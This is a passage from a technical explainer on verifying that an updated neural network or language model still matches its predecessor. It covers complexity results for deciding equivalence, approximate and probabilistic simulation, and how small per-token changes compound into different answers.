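distance(old, new) ≤ error of old stand-in + distance between stand-ins + error of new stand-in.

The middle term is zero, but the other two remain. If each automaton may be off by 0.01, the networks may differ by up to 0.02. Similarly, if each automaton agrees with its network on 99 per cent of requests, the check guarantees that the two networks agree on at least 98 per cent. Out of a million requests, up to 20,000 answers could have changed. Many updates change fewer answers than that, so the check could pass whether or not they caused any regressions.

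The agreement rates usually come from samples too, so the guarantee is statistical. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (2025) states this limit explicitly. It extracts automata that can store a few input values and checks whether small changes to an input alter their verdicts. Its theorem applies only to the automaton, so the network may still change its verdict when the automaton does not.

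Extraction can help find regressions even when it cannot rule them out. If the extracted automata differ on some input, the engineer can run both networks on it to see whether the difference is real. The register automata tool does this kind of check and reports a failure only when the input also changes the network's own classification.

A stand-in for a single prompt can have a much smaller error. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) follows a model's possible continuations token by token, drops branches whose probability is below a threshold, and bounds the resulting error. Suppose that for one prompt the dropped branches of each version have a total probability of 0.02. In the remaining branches, a forbidden answer has a probability of 0.05 for the old version and 0.06 for the new. The true values lie between 0.05 and 0.07 for the old version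 and between 0.06 and 0.08 for the new. The intervals overlap, so the new version may be worse or slightly better. A lower threshold would narrow both intervals but leave more branches to follow, and the engineer would have to repeat the calculation for every prompt.

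## What can be decided about two networks, and at what cost

An engineer could avoid the errors of a stand-in by comparing the two networks directly. Whether a program can do this, and how long it would take, depends on the type of network, the maximum text length and the numerical precision allowed.

Most known results concern equivalence, but they also apply to simulation, because the two are the same for deterministic, input-complete systems such as recurrent networks. If no program can decide whether two such networks are equivalent, then none can decide whether one simulates the other.

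For language models, this comparison has to use next-token probabilities, not sampled tokens. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) point out in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* that softmax never gives a token zero probability. If only the tokens were compared, any language model could match every step of any other with the same vocabulary, so every update would pass.

### Recurrent networks that run programs

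Chen and colleagues proved that equivalence is undecidable for recurrent networks with a single ReLU layer, rational weights and a softmax output. No program can correctly determine, for every pair of such networks, whether they are equivalent. The proof relies on the halting problem, the result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops.

A recurrent network can carry out any program if its numbers can have unlimited digits. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) summarises the construction, which Siegelmann and Sontag published in 1995. One hidden value stores a stack of bits as the base-4 digits of a fraction. To put a new bit on top, the network divides the fraction by 4 and adds the bit as the new first digit. Two such stacks provide enough memory for any program.

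Chen and colleagues add a signal, the difference between two hidden values, that equals 1 at the step when the program stops and 0 at every other step. They turn the network into a language model with two tokens, the letter *a* and an end marker. The score of *a* is always 0, and the score of the end marker equals the signal. While the signal is 0, each token has a probability of 50 per cent. If the program stops, the end marker's probability rises to 73 per cent at that step.

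The second network always gives each token a probability of 50 per cent. The two networks are equivalent exactly when the program never stops, so an algorithm that decided equivalence would solve the halting problem. The same construction shows that no algorithm can always find the smallest number of hidden units an equivalent network would need, which a developer might want to know before compressing a model.

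### Limits on length and exactness

Marzouk and de la Higuera asked whether easier versions of the question are decidable. They compared a recurrent network with a probabilistic automaton, a finite transition system with a probability on each step. Exact equivalence is still undecidable, because a one-state automaton can replace the network that always gives 50 per cent.

Comparing two networks only on texts of up to m tokens has been proved EXP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a program can solve in exponential time. Some of those problems are known to require exponential time. The result depends on measuring difficulty against the number of digits in m. One million has only seven digits, so a million steps count as exponential. The proof uses texts made of a single letter, and there is only one such text of each length. For a limit of one million, a computer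 could settle this case by running the network once on a million letters, although the numbers in the computation might get longer at every step. With a real vocabulary, the main obstacle is the number of different texts, which plays no part in the proof.

Allowing a tolerance c can make the question decidable. If each model's probabilities for all finite texts add up to 1, which Chen and colleagues call consistency, a program can decide whether any text's probability differs between the models by more than c. It goes through the texts one by one, comparing the two probabilities and adding up each model's total, until at most c remains for each model, because no remaining text can then differ by more than c. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove this for a network and an automaton, but the argument also works for two networks.

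No program can tell for every network whether it is consistent, and the test can miss a complete change in behaviour. Suppose the old version spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 harmless texts and the new version over 1,000 harmful ones. No text's probability changes by more than 0.001, so the update passes with c = 0.01.

Marzouk and de la Higuera also proved that this tolerant comparison is NP-hard when the texts have a length limit, even if the network stores each number in two bits. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a program can check quickly. In the proof, a text of zeros and ones stands for an assignment of values to the variables of a logical formula. The automaton makes a text more likely the more parts of the formula its assignment satisfies, and the network gives all texts of the same length equal probability. Finding the largest difference therefore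 means finding the assignment that satisfies the most parts. But this network has no memory, and the difficulty comes entirely from the automaton, so the result does not directly apply to two networks.

### Transformers and tilings

Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that deciding whether two transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete if they use unique hard attention, which selects exactly one position in the text. The problem is therefore among the hardest that a program can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Deciding whether two deterministic finite automata are equivalent takes only polynomial time.

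The proof uses a tiling puzzle. Each tile is a square with a colour on every edge, and the task is to fill a grid 2^N tiles wide and of any height so that touching edges match. The grid can represent a computation, with each row showing the computer's memory one step after the previous row. A text can describe the grid by listing its tiles row by row, each with its column number in binary.

To check a tile against the one in the previous row, the transformer has to find the most recent tile with the same column number, which a single attention layer can do. A transformer whose size grows only polynomially with N can therefore check a grid more than a million tiles wide when N = 20. The puzzle has no solution exactly when this transformer is equivalent to one that accepts no input.

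This result holds even if every number has a fixed number of bits, but it requires texts of unlimited length. It also depends on how the attention works. If every layer attends only to earlier positions and chooses the *first* of several equally good matches instead of the last, the complexity of deciding whether the transformer accepts at least one text drops to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in exponential time.

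Real language models use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over positions. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues proved in *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) that no program can always decide whether a softmax transformer with two attention layers accepts at least one text. A transformer that accepts no text is equivalent to one that rejects everything, so equivalence is undecidable too.

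Their proof builds a transformer that checks solutions to polynomial equations. No program can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers, a result known as the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem. Take the equation x² − 2y² = 1, where x is the number of *a*'s in a text and y the number of *b*'s. One solution is x = 3 and y = 2, so the transformer should accept *aaabb*. With an end marker, this text has six positions, and the transformer processes it as follows:

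1. Attention with equal weights averages over all positions and finds the share of each symbol: 3/6 for *a*, 2/6 for *b* and 1/6 for the end marker.
2. Every *a* position writes down 3/6 and every other position writes 0. The average of these six numbers is 9/36, which is x² divided by 36. The same procedure gives 4/36 for *b* and 1/36 for the end marker.
3. The last layer computes 9/36 − 2 × 4/36 − 1/36 = 0. Because the result is zero, the equation holds and the transformer accepts.

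Longer texts require more precise numbers. For a million letters, the transformer must distinguish zero from about 10⁻¹², which takes about 40 bits. Sälzer and colleagues note that, for their main results, the number of bits only needs to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) had already proved undecidability under this condition for a more complicated architecture.

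### Feedforward networks

Comparing two feedforward networks means comparing the functions they compute. Each ReLU unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its input through. If we fix which units are on, each network is a linear function, and two linear functions are easy to compare. But two networks with 1,000 ReLU units in total can have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, combinations of on and off units.

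*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that deciding exact equivalence takes polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer and is coNP-complete for any fixed number of layers greater than one. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a proof that a program can check quickly. Here the proof is a pattern of active units for which the two networks compute different linear functions. coNP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no polynomial-time algorithm for them is known.

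Networks with one hidden layer are easier to compare because each unit bends the function along one straight boundary. A program can check at each boundary that both networks bend by the same amount. In Bollig's network for the larger of two numbers, ReLU(x₂) and −ReLU(−x₂) both bend at x₂ = 0, but the bends cancel and the two terms add up to x₂. This method no longer works with a second layer, because a second-layer unit's boundary can itself bend where it meets a first-layer boundary.

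Checking whether two networks always give the same output can be as hard as solving the following puzzle. Four teams must each send one person to a meeting, and all four people must already know each other. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes a construction by Froese and colleagues that turns this puzzle into a network with one hidden layer. The network's largest possible output is 10 if a suitable group exists and at most 9 if none does. Passing that output through a ReLU unit that first subtracts 9 gives a network that returns zero everywhere exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Checking whether this network matches one that always returns zero therefore shows whether the puzzle has a solution.

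*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proved that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, the exponent in the running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs, which limits how much having few inputs can help. OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 also refuted that hypothesis, so this bound no longer has a proof, but again the refutation has no practical effect yet.

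For two versions of a trained network, exact equivalence is usually the wrong question, because a single input is normally enough to show that they differ. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, consider two looser criteria:

- **ε-equivalence:** the networks' numerical outputs differ by less than ε on every input in a given set.
- **Top-1 equivalence:** the networks choose the same class on every input in a given set.

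Neither criterion implies the other. Suppose ε = 0.05 and the scores for "cat" and "dog" change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51. Each score changes by only 0.02, which is within ε, but the chosen class changes from "cat" to "dog". If the scores instead change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the chosen class is still "cat", but each score changes by 0.3, which exceeds ε.

Researchers already knew that ε-equivalence is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, and Teuber and colleagues proved the same for Top-1 equivalence. Conditional equivalence, which requires agreement only where the old version is right, cannot be easier in general, because it is the same as full equivalence when the old version is always right.

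### When the checker can only run the model

The fast method for networks with one hidden layer requires access to their weights, but customers of a commercial language model can usually only send inputs and read the answers. Agarwal and colleagues note that, in the worst case, a reliable checker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs.

A checker that works by trying inputs must try every one before approving an update if it is never to approve a changed version. If it approved an update with one input untried, it would also approve a version that gave the same answers on all the other inputs but differed from the old version on that one. Knowing everything about the old version does not help, because the uncertainty is about the new one.

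*Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) gives an example of two functions that differ on a single input. One is the OR function, which returns 0 only when all its input bits are 0, and the other always returns 1. With 100 bits, trying every input at a million per second would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, trying all texts of up to three tokens at that rate would take about 32 years.

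The argument applies to guarantees that *nothing* has changed. Frequent changes are much easier to find. If two versions differ on one input in a thousand, a random sample of 3,000 inputs has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one on which they differ.

### What carries over to deployed models

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that theorists let a transformer read texts of any length, just as a finite automaton can. Real models have a fixed context window of, for example, 256k tokens, and a fixed number of bits for each number. Several of the results depend on removing one or both of these limits:

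| Comparison | Result | Limits that the proof removes |
|---|---|---|
| Two recurrent networks | undecidable | text length and precision |
| Recurrent network and probabilistic automaton, up to m tokens | EXP-hard | precision, with m given in digits |
| Two transformers with unique hard attention | EXPSPACE-complete | text length |
| Two transformers with softmax attention | undecidable | text length and precision |
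| Two ReLU feedforward networks, ε or Top-1 | coNP-complete | precision |

The undecidability proofs do not apply to deployed models. A 16-bit number holds at most eight base-4 digits, so a recurrent network using 16-bit numbers cannot store a long stack in one. A transformer with a limited window cannot test large solutions to an equation. For example, the smallest solution of x² − 61y² = 1 with y > 0 has x = 1,766,319,049. The text encoding this solution would be thousands of times longer than a 256k-token window.

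With both limits in place, a program could in principle run the two versions on every possible text, so equivalence is decidable, but deciding it can still be very hard. According to *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, deciding whether a transformer accepts any text within a length limit is NEXP-complete if the limit is given in digits, and NP-complete if the problem's size includes the full length of the longest allowed text.

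The second case is closer to real language models, because their billions of weights take up much more space than the longest text they can read. Their equivalence problem is in coNP, like that of feedforward networks, because a program can easily confirm that two versions disagree on a given text by running both. It may still be hard to find a text on which they disagree.

### Whether trained versions are easier to compare

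Many of these proofs compare a specially built network with a trivial one, such as a network that always returns zero. An update normally involves two trained networks, often with similar weights, and worst-case results do not show that such pairs are hard to compare.

Similar weights alone do not make the problem easy, however. Suppose we multiply the output of the team-puzzle network by one more weight, which is 0 in the old version and 0.001 in the new one. The versions differ only in that weight, but deciding whether they are exactly equivalent is still at least as hard as solving the puzzle. If real updates are easier to check, it must be because of the kinds of networks that training produces.

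*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* gives a polynomial-time test of exact equivalence for generic three-layer networks with a bottleneck, where "generic" means that the weights avoid certain exceptional coincidences. Without either condition, the problem is coNP-hard again. A similar theorem for ε-equivalence or Top-1 equivalence would be more useful, especially if engineers could check its conditions on a trained network's weights.

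There is also some evidence that transformers can learn the kinds of computation used in the hard cases. Sälzer and colleagues trained softmax transformers to judge whether the number of *b*'s in a text was at most the k-th power of the number of *a*'s, for k from 1 to 5. The transformers were right at least 99 per cent of the time on texts of up to 500 letters and at least 94 per cent on texts of 501 to 1,000 letters. The undecidability proof uses this kind of counting, although the trained networks do it only approximately. The proof for unique hard attention instead needs very large counters, and Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether transformers learn such compact constructions.

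The most direct evidence would come from timing a checker that always reaches the right answer eventually, both on pairs of successive versions of networks of increasing size and on pairs of unrelated networks of the same sizes. If the time grew exponentially for both, the worst case would be a good guide to practice. If it grew much more slowly for successive versions, their similarity would be making the check easier. Each criterion would need a separate test, because Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the differences between two networks speeds up checks of ε-equivalence but not of Top-1 equivalence.

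## Simulation with tolerances and probabilities

ε-equivalence compares two networks one output at a time, but in a recurrent network, a difference that is negligible at first may grow from step to step. Approximate simulation extends the tolerance to entire runs.

### Matching steps within a tolerance

Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, define approximate simulation for systems whose outputs have a distance between them, such as speeds or temperatures. As with the lamps, each state has an output. A set R of pairs (s, t), with s from the old version and t from the new, is an ε-approximate simulation if every pair in it meets two conditions:

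- **Outputs:** the outputs of s and t differ by at most ε.
- **Steps:** for every step s —a→ s′ of the old version, the new version has a step t —a→ t′ such that (s′, t′) is also in R.

If R also pairs each start state of the old version with a start state of the new one, then old ⪯_ε new. With ε = 0 this is ordinary simulation. The tolerance only helps where outputs can differ slightly. A cruise control either sends *disable control* or doesn't, so its repair would still fail the test for any small ε.

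*Observer-based correct-by-design controller synthesis* (Haesaert, Van den Hof and Abate, 2015) uses a looser definition of simulation, which lets the second system match a step using a different input. This suits controller design, where the engineer can choose the inputs. In a comparison of two model versions, the user chooses the inputs, so both versions must receive the same ones.

As with exact simulation, an engineer can sometimes prove the relation without listing pairs of states, by finding a suitable function V that assigns a number to each pair. V(s, t) must be at least the difference between the outputs of s and t, and for every step of the old version, the new version must have a matching step that does not increase V. If V is at most ε for the start states, then both V and the difference between the outputs stay at most ε throughout the run. Girard and Pappas call V a simulation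 function and compare it to the Lyapunov functions that control engineers use to prove stability.

Suppose each version stores a single real number, which is also its output, and both start at 0. With input x, the old version replaces its number h with 0.9h + x, and the new version replaces its number k with 0.9k + x + 0.01. If the two numbers differ by d, they differ by at most 0.9d + 0.01 after the next step. The difference d cannot itself serve as V, because it rises from 0 to 0.01 in the first step. But V = max(d, 0.1) works:

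- If d is at most 0.1, the next difference is at most 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1.
- If d is greater than 0.1, the next difference is smaller than d.

V therefore never increases, and it starts at 0.1, so the outputs stay within 0.1 of each other for every input sequence, however long.

A computer can find suitable functions for linear systems by solving equations. Girard and Pappas did this to prove that a system with 100 variables would never enter an unsafe region. Computing every state the full system could reach took 51 seconds. A model with six variables took less than a second, but its error was too large to settle the question. With a ten-variable model, they proved the system safe in about four seconds, including the time to calculate the model's error.

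### Systems that shrink or stretch differences

The example depends on the factor 0.9, which shrinks an existing difference before the next 0.01 arrives. With a factor of 1.1, the same discrepancy grows exponentially:

| Steps | Factor 0.9 | Factor 1 | Factor 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,378 |

The same argument applies to recurrent networks. Suppose each step of the old network multiplies the distance between any two hidden states by at most λ < 1 when both receive the same input. Suppose also that the old and new networks' next hidden states differ by at most c whenever they start a step from the same hidden state and input. If the two networks' hidden states are a distance d apart, they are at most λd + c apart after the next step. The distance therefore never exceeds c/(1 − λ) if both networks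 start from the same state. Only the old network has to shrink differences. Finding c means comparing two feedforward networks, because a single step has no recurrence.

Many recurrent networks keep their hidden values between −1 and 1, so a difference cannot reach 1,378. It can still grow until the two hidden states are unrelated.

### Ten updates, ten tolerances

Exact simulation carries over from one update to the next, but in approximate simulation the tolerances add up. Girard and Pappas prove that if version 2 simulates version 1 within ε and version 3 simulates version 2 within δ, then version 3 simulates version 1 within ε + δ. The proof links states through version 2, as before, and adds the two output differences. For a fixed ε above zero, ⪯_ε is therefore not a preorder.

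After ten updates with a tolerance of ε each, the outputs may have drifted by up to 10ε. If each update makes a thermostat read 0.1 degrees higher, every update passes with ε = 0.1, but the final version reads a full degree higher than the original. The changes may also cancel out, and comparing the first and last versions directly would then show a much smaller difference. A company can prevent the drift by certifying every release against the same baseline. It must then choose a new baseline whenever it deliberately changes the behaviour by more than ε.

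Drift also uses up safety margins. Suppose the old version's outputs always stay at least 0.5 away from any unsafe value. If every output of the new version is within 0.1 of one the old version could have produced, the new version keeps a margin of at least 0.4, but after five such updates the margin may be zero.

### Finite models of stable systems

Some systems with infinitely many states have a finite approximate model, to which the elimination procedure applies. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (Pola, Girard and Tabuada, 2007) proves that such a model exists for incrementally stable systems with a bounded state space. A system is incrementally stable if any two runs with the same inputs converge, wherever they start.

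The model's states are points on a grid over the state space, and each step ends by rounding to the nearest point. With a spacing of η, rounding adds an error of at most η/2. For the system with factor 0.9, the error stays within ε as long as 0.9ε + η/2 ≤ ε, so η can be at most 0.2ε. For ε = 0.1, the spacing can be 0.02. If the inputs are small enough to keep the stored number between −1 and 1, the model has 101 states.

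For systems that hold each input constant for a time τ, the general condition is

β(ε, τ) + γ(μ) + η/2 ≤ ε.

Here β(ε, τ) is the largest difference that can remain after time τ if the initial difference is ε, and γ(μ) is the effect of rounding the inputs to a grid with spacing μ. Since β shrinks towards zero over time, suitable values of τ, μ and η always exist. The result is an approximate bisimulation, so each system can match the other's steps to within ε.

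Pola and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a pendulum that has strong friction and a motor. Their model has 25 states, from five positions and five velocities, and about 20,000 possible inputs. They give its precision as 0.25, but their formula for β understates how far apart two pendulums can remain. According to the formula, two pendulums that start 0.25 apart differ by at most 0.024 after two seconds. Under the pendulum's equations, if both start at rest near the bottom and the motor is off, they are still about 0.13 apart. This doesn't affect the theorem, but the pendulum model needs a finer grid or a longer time step.

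Without stability, there may be no such model. Pola and colleagues consider a system in which the distance between any two states grows exponentially. A model whose states can be listed one by one must use the same state for two different real numbers, because there are more real numbers than list entries. The runs that start from those two numbers eventually move more than 2ε apart, and then no single output can be within ε of both.

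These models could help compare two versions of a stable network. The errors of the two models add up, as they do with extracted automata, but here they have a limit that holds for every input. The obstacle is the size of the grid, which has 10^d cells for d dimensions if each dimension is divided into ten. A recurrent network with 4,096 hidden values would need 10^4,096 cells, which is far fewer than its 10^19,728 exact states in 16-bit arithmetic but still far too many to list.

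Grids remain useful for physical systems with few variables. Under a related stability condition, *Compositional Synthesis of Finite Abstractions for Networks of Systems* (2018) constructs finite models of systems that run in discrete steps, as recurrent networks do. *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (2026) uses a finite, approximately bisimilar model of a linear system to plan robot arm movements. A simulation function is more promising for a large network because it needs no grid.

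### Which recurrent networks are stable

A network with one hidden value h and the update rule h′ = tanh(wh + x) shows what stability requires. Tanh maps every number to between −1 and 1 and never increases the distance between two numbers. If w is between −1 and 1, each step therefore multiplies the distance between two hidden values by at most |w|, given the same input. If w = 2 and the input is always 0, hidden values of 0.01 and −0.01 move apart until they are close to 0.96 and −0.96.

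Researchers have found similar conditions for the main types of recurrent network. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (2020) gives inequalities on the weights of gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM. A developer can check these inequalities after training or impose them during training. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) collects conditions for four types, including GRUs and LSTMs, assuming inputs between −1 and 1. One of the types predicts the next value from the last N time steps. The product of its weight matrices' norms (the most each matrix can stretch a list of numbers) must be below a limit proportional to 1/√N, so a network that uses more time steps needs smaller weights. *An incremental input-to-state stability condition* (2022) covers a more general class of recurrent networks.

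These conditions guarantee stability, but a network may fail them and still be stable. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) calls the GRU conditions conservative because they rely on worst-case bounds. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) relaxes an earlier LSTM condition by using the limited range of the hidden values.

Incremental stability also rules out some kinds of memory. The network that tracks whether it has read an odd or even number of ones isn't incrementally stable, because two runs that start in different cases never converge, however many identical inputs follow. This is true even though a two-state automaton describes the network's task exactly. Pola and colleagues note that their proof needs convergence only for states within ε of each other. This weaker condition can allow a network to remember a bit, provided that its hidden state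 never comes close to the boundary between the two values.

### The largest difference between two feedforward networks

*Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) applies the idea to feedforward networks. Because these networks have no memory, the approximate bisimulation error is the largest difference between the two networks' outputs on any input in a given set.

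To calculate the error between two networks, Xiang and Shao merge them into one. Both halves receive the same input, and the weights between them are zero. If one network has fewer layers, extra layers pass its values along unchanged. A final layer subtracts one output from the other. For example, Bollig's exact and approximate networks for the larger of two numbers return −5 and 0.07 for the inputs −5 and −5, so the merged network returns −5 − 0.07 = −5.07. Xiang and Shao prove that the merged output always equals the difference, so any program that bounds a network's outputs can also bound the error.

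In their first test, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 10 units to imitate a random network with five layers of 50. The error was 26.12. Interpreting that figure requires knowing the outputs' normal range and how much error is acceptable for the application.

The second test used networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. Xiang and Shao compressed 27 of these networks to two layers of 10 units, with errors between 0.0013 and 0.18. If all of a small network's outputs are farther than its error from every unsafe output, the original is safe too. This method proved 18 of the originals safe. It left the other nine undecided, and checks on the original networks found six safe and three unsafe.

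Checking the 27 small networks took 13 seconds in total, compared with 2,238 seconds for the originals. But the nine undecided originals took 1,792 of those seconds, so the method saves only about a fifth of the time. These times also seem to exclude calculating the errors, which requires analysing merged networks that contain the originals.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) uses the same merging method for networks that control a physical system. An error in one decision affects the situation in which the network makes its next one, so it again matters whether the whole system reduces or amplifies differences.

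### Merging similar units

*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) applies bisimulation to the units inside a single network to make it smaller. Two units in the same layer are equivalent if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total weight from each group of equivalent units in the previous layer. Suppose units A and B always have equal values. A unit that gives them weights of 1 and 3 computes the same value as an otherwise identical unit that gives them weights of 2 and 2, because both multiply the common value by 4. The smaller network merges A and B into one unit and the other two into a second unit, which gives the first a weight of 4.

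Prabhakar proves that the smaller network has the same outputs as the original. Her algorithm finds the smallest network that this kind of merging can produce. It starts with large groups and splits them until all units in a group are equivalent, much as the elimination procedure deletes pairs.

Trained weights rarely add up to exactly the same totals, so Prabhakar also defines a δ-bisimulation, in which biases and total weights may differ by up to δ. With this tolerance, there is no longer a single best grouping. For example, if δ = 0.2, a unit with weight 1.0 can join one with 0.8 or one with 1.2, but the three cannot all be in the same group.

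Her bound on the resulting error grows from layer to layer like the differences in the stretching example. An error of e in one layer becomes at most 2ae + b in the next. For ReLU networks, a is the number of units per layer times the largest weight, and b is proportional to δ and never smaller than δ. After k layers, the error is at most

b((2a)^k − 1)/(2a − 1).

The published formula has 2/a where its derivation gives 2a. For a network the size of those in ACAS Xu, with 50 units per layer and a largest weight of 0.5, 2a is 50. After seven layers, including the output layer, the bound is at least 16 billion times δ, which is too loose to show whether the true error is tiny.

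Prabhakar reports no experiments. Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, implemented a similar method and tested it on standard image-recognition tasks. They also allowed a combination of several units to replace another unit. If one ReLU unit without a bias has exactly twice the weights of another, its output is always twice as large, but Prabhakar's definition does not relate the two.

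Chau and colleagues found that comparing units by their values on sample inputs worked better than comparing their weights. Their proven error bound is tighter than the one based on bisimulation, but they call it "still not very practical". On new images, the error stayed close to or below the error on the samples. This is encouraging, but these tests don't guarantee the same result for every input.

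An engineer could compare two versions by looking for units in one network that match units in the other. This might work after light compression. It is less likely to work after retraining, because even networks that compute the same function may use units that don't match.

### A tolerance that holds for most inputs

A network fails a check of every input if it exceeds the tolerance on even one. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) consider this too strict for compressed networks. If one compressed version exceeds the tolerance on 0.5 per cent of inputs and another on 10 per cent, both fail, although the first is much closer to the original. The SimCert certificate instead requires the original and compressed networks' outputs to be within ε of each other on at least a share γ of the inputs.

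The tool first bounds the difference between the networks by two linear formulas and then calculates how often the difference can exceed ε. In one example, an input x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. For ε = 0.5, an older inequality guarantees that at least 13.9 per cent of inputs are within the tolerance. The inequality Li and colleagues use, which accounts for how much the difference varies, guarantees 23.6 per cent. Both figures are far too low in this case. The upper formula never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one falls below −0.5 only when x is less than about −0.56, so at least 78 per cent of inputs are within the tolerance.

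The certificate also does not specify where the remaining inputs are or how badly the network fails on them. Li and colleagues define the share by volume, so regions of equal size count equally. For a collision-avoidance system, the situations just before a collision may fill only a thousandth of the input volume, so a new version could be wrong in all of them and still pass with γ = 0.999.

### Matching probabilities

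The certificate of Li and colleagues treats the input as random, but each network gives one fixed output for a given input, unlike a language model that samples its tokens. Kim Larsen and Arne Skou extended bisimulation to systems with random steps in *Bisimulation through Probabilistic Testing* (1991). Two states are equivalent if, for every action, they have the same total probability of moving into each group of equivalent states. For example, suppose a vending machine enters each of two identical coffee states with probability 0.3 and a tea state with probability 0.4. It is equivalent to a machine that enters a single coffee state with probability 0.6 and the tea state with probability 0.4. Prabhakar based her definition on this one, but hers adds up the weights coming into a unit instead of the probabilities of the steps leaving a state.

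Roberto Segala and Nancy Lynch introduced probabilistic simulation, in which the new version may do more than the old one. After a coin, suppose the old machine accepts only coffee with a probability of 0.6 and only tea with 0.4. The new machine accepts both drinks with a probability of 0.5, only coffee with 0.3 and only tea with 0.2. To match them, we divide the old probabilities among the new states:

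| | New: both drinks | New: coffee only | New: tea only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old: coffee only** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Old: tea only** | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |

The rows add up to the old probabilities and the columns to the new ones. Every entry above zero pairs an old state with a new one that can do at least as much, so the new machine simulates the old one. Segala and Lynch also cover systems that combine random and nondeterministic choices, in which the new version can match a step by choosing at random among several of its own steps.

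Retraining changes almost all of a language model's next-token probabilities, so the new version would fail these exact checks and we again need a distance. A common one comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards:

d(s, t) = |reward(s) − reward(t)| + γ · W(s, t)

Here γ is a discount factor below 1, not the share of inputs in a SimCert certificate. W(s, t) is the Wasserstein distance between the probabilities of the next states. It is the smallest total we can get by filling in a table like the one above, multiplying each entry by the distance between the two states it pairs, and adding the results. Since W depends on d, the equation defines the distance in terms of itself. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, the equation has exactly one solution and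 no distance exceeds the range of the rewards divided by 1 − γ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 10.

This distance can miss a regression in two ways. It discounts later differences, so a loss of one full reward after 50 steps adds only about 0.005. It also captures only differences that affect the rewards, so if the reward is always zero, the distance between any two states is zero, however differently they behave.

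The probabilities usually come from a learned model too, which adds another error. With γ = 0.9, the distance may be off by up to 20 times that model's error. *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (2025) derives similar bounds for systems that see only part of their environment.

### From one token to a different answer

To sample a token, a program can divide the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per token, each as wide as that token's probability, and choose the token whose interval contains a random number. Suppose the old version is equally likely to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No", and the new version lowers the probability of "Yes" from 50 to 49.9 per cent. If the program draws 0.4995 for both versions, the old one answers "Yes" and the new one "No". Each version then continues from its own first word, so the two answers may argue for opposite conclusions.

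Greedy decoding can turn an equally small change in probability into a permanent change in output. If the probability of "Yes" falls from 50.1 to 49.9 per cent, the new version always outputs "No" where the old one always output "Yes". In both cases, the different token influences every token after it, so differences between the versions may not shrink as they would in a stable system.

Sampling limits how much the *frequency* of an answer can change. Let D be the largest change in the probability of any set of outputs, which is half the distance used in the weighted-automaton identity test. If D is at most 0.001 for each token, then D for whole answers of 1,000 tokens is at most 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 per cent. This is a worst case, and many different answers are equally good, but a small distance for each token may guarantee little about a whole answer.

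As with the identity test, even a small D for whole answers can hide a serious regression. If D = 0.001, a service that gives a million answers a day could go from one dangerous answer a day to about a thousand.

The Wasserstein distance can take into account how severe a change in behaviour is. Suppose replacing a harmless answer with a dangerous one counts as a distance of 1,000. An update that passes with a tolerance of 0.01 can then raise the probability of dangerous answers by at most one in 100,000. But someone has to decide which answers are dangerous and how much each should count.

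Limiting the ratio of the probabilities avoids that decision. If no answer may become more than 1 per cent more likely than before, a one-in-a-million failure stays at about one in a million. But if the limit applies to each token, it compounds over the answer. After 1,000 tokens, an answer could be about 21,000 times as likely as before, and the one-in-a-million failure could happen about once in 48 answers. The limit would have to apply to whole answers, and there are far too many possible answers to compare one by one.

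## Comparing two networks layer by layer

After light compression or a short round of retraining, most of a network's weights are close to their old values. The merged networks of Xiang and Shao do not use this similarity, because the two halves stay separate until the last layer subtracts one output from the other. In 2020, Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced differential verification, which goes through both networks together and bounds the difference between them at every layer.

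### One neuron in two versions

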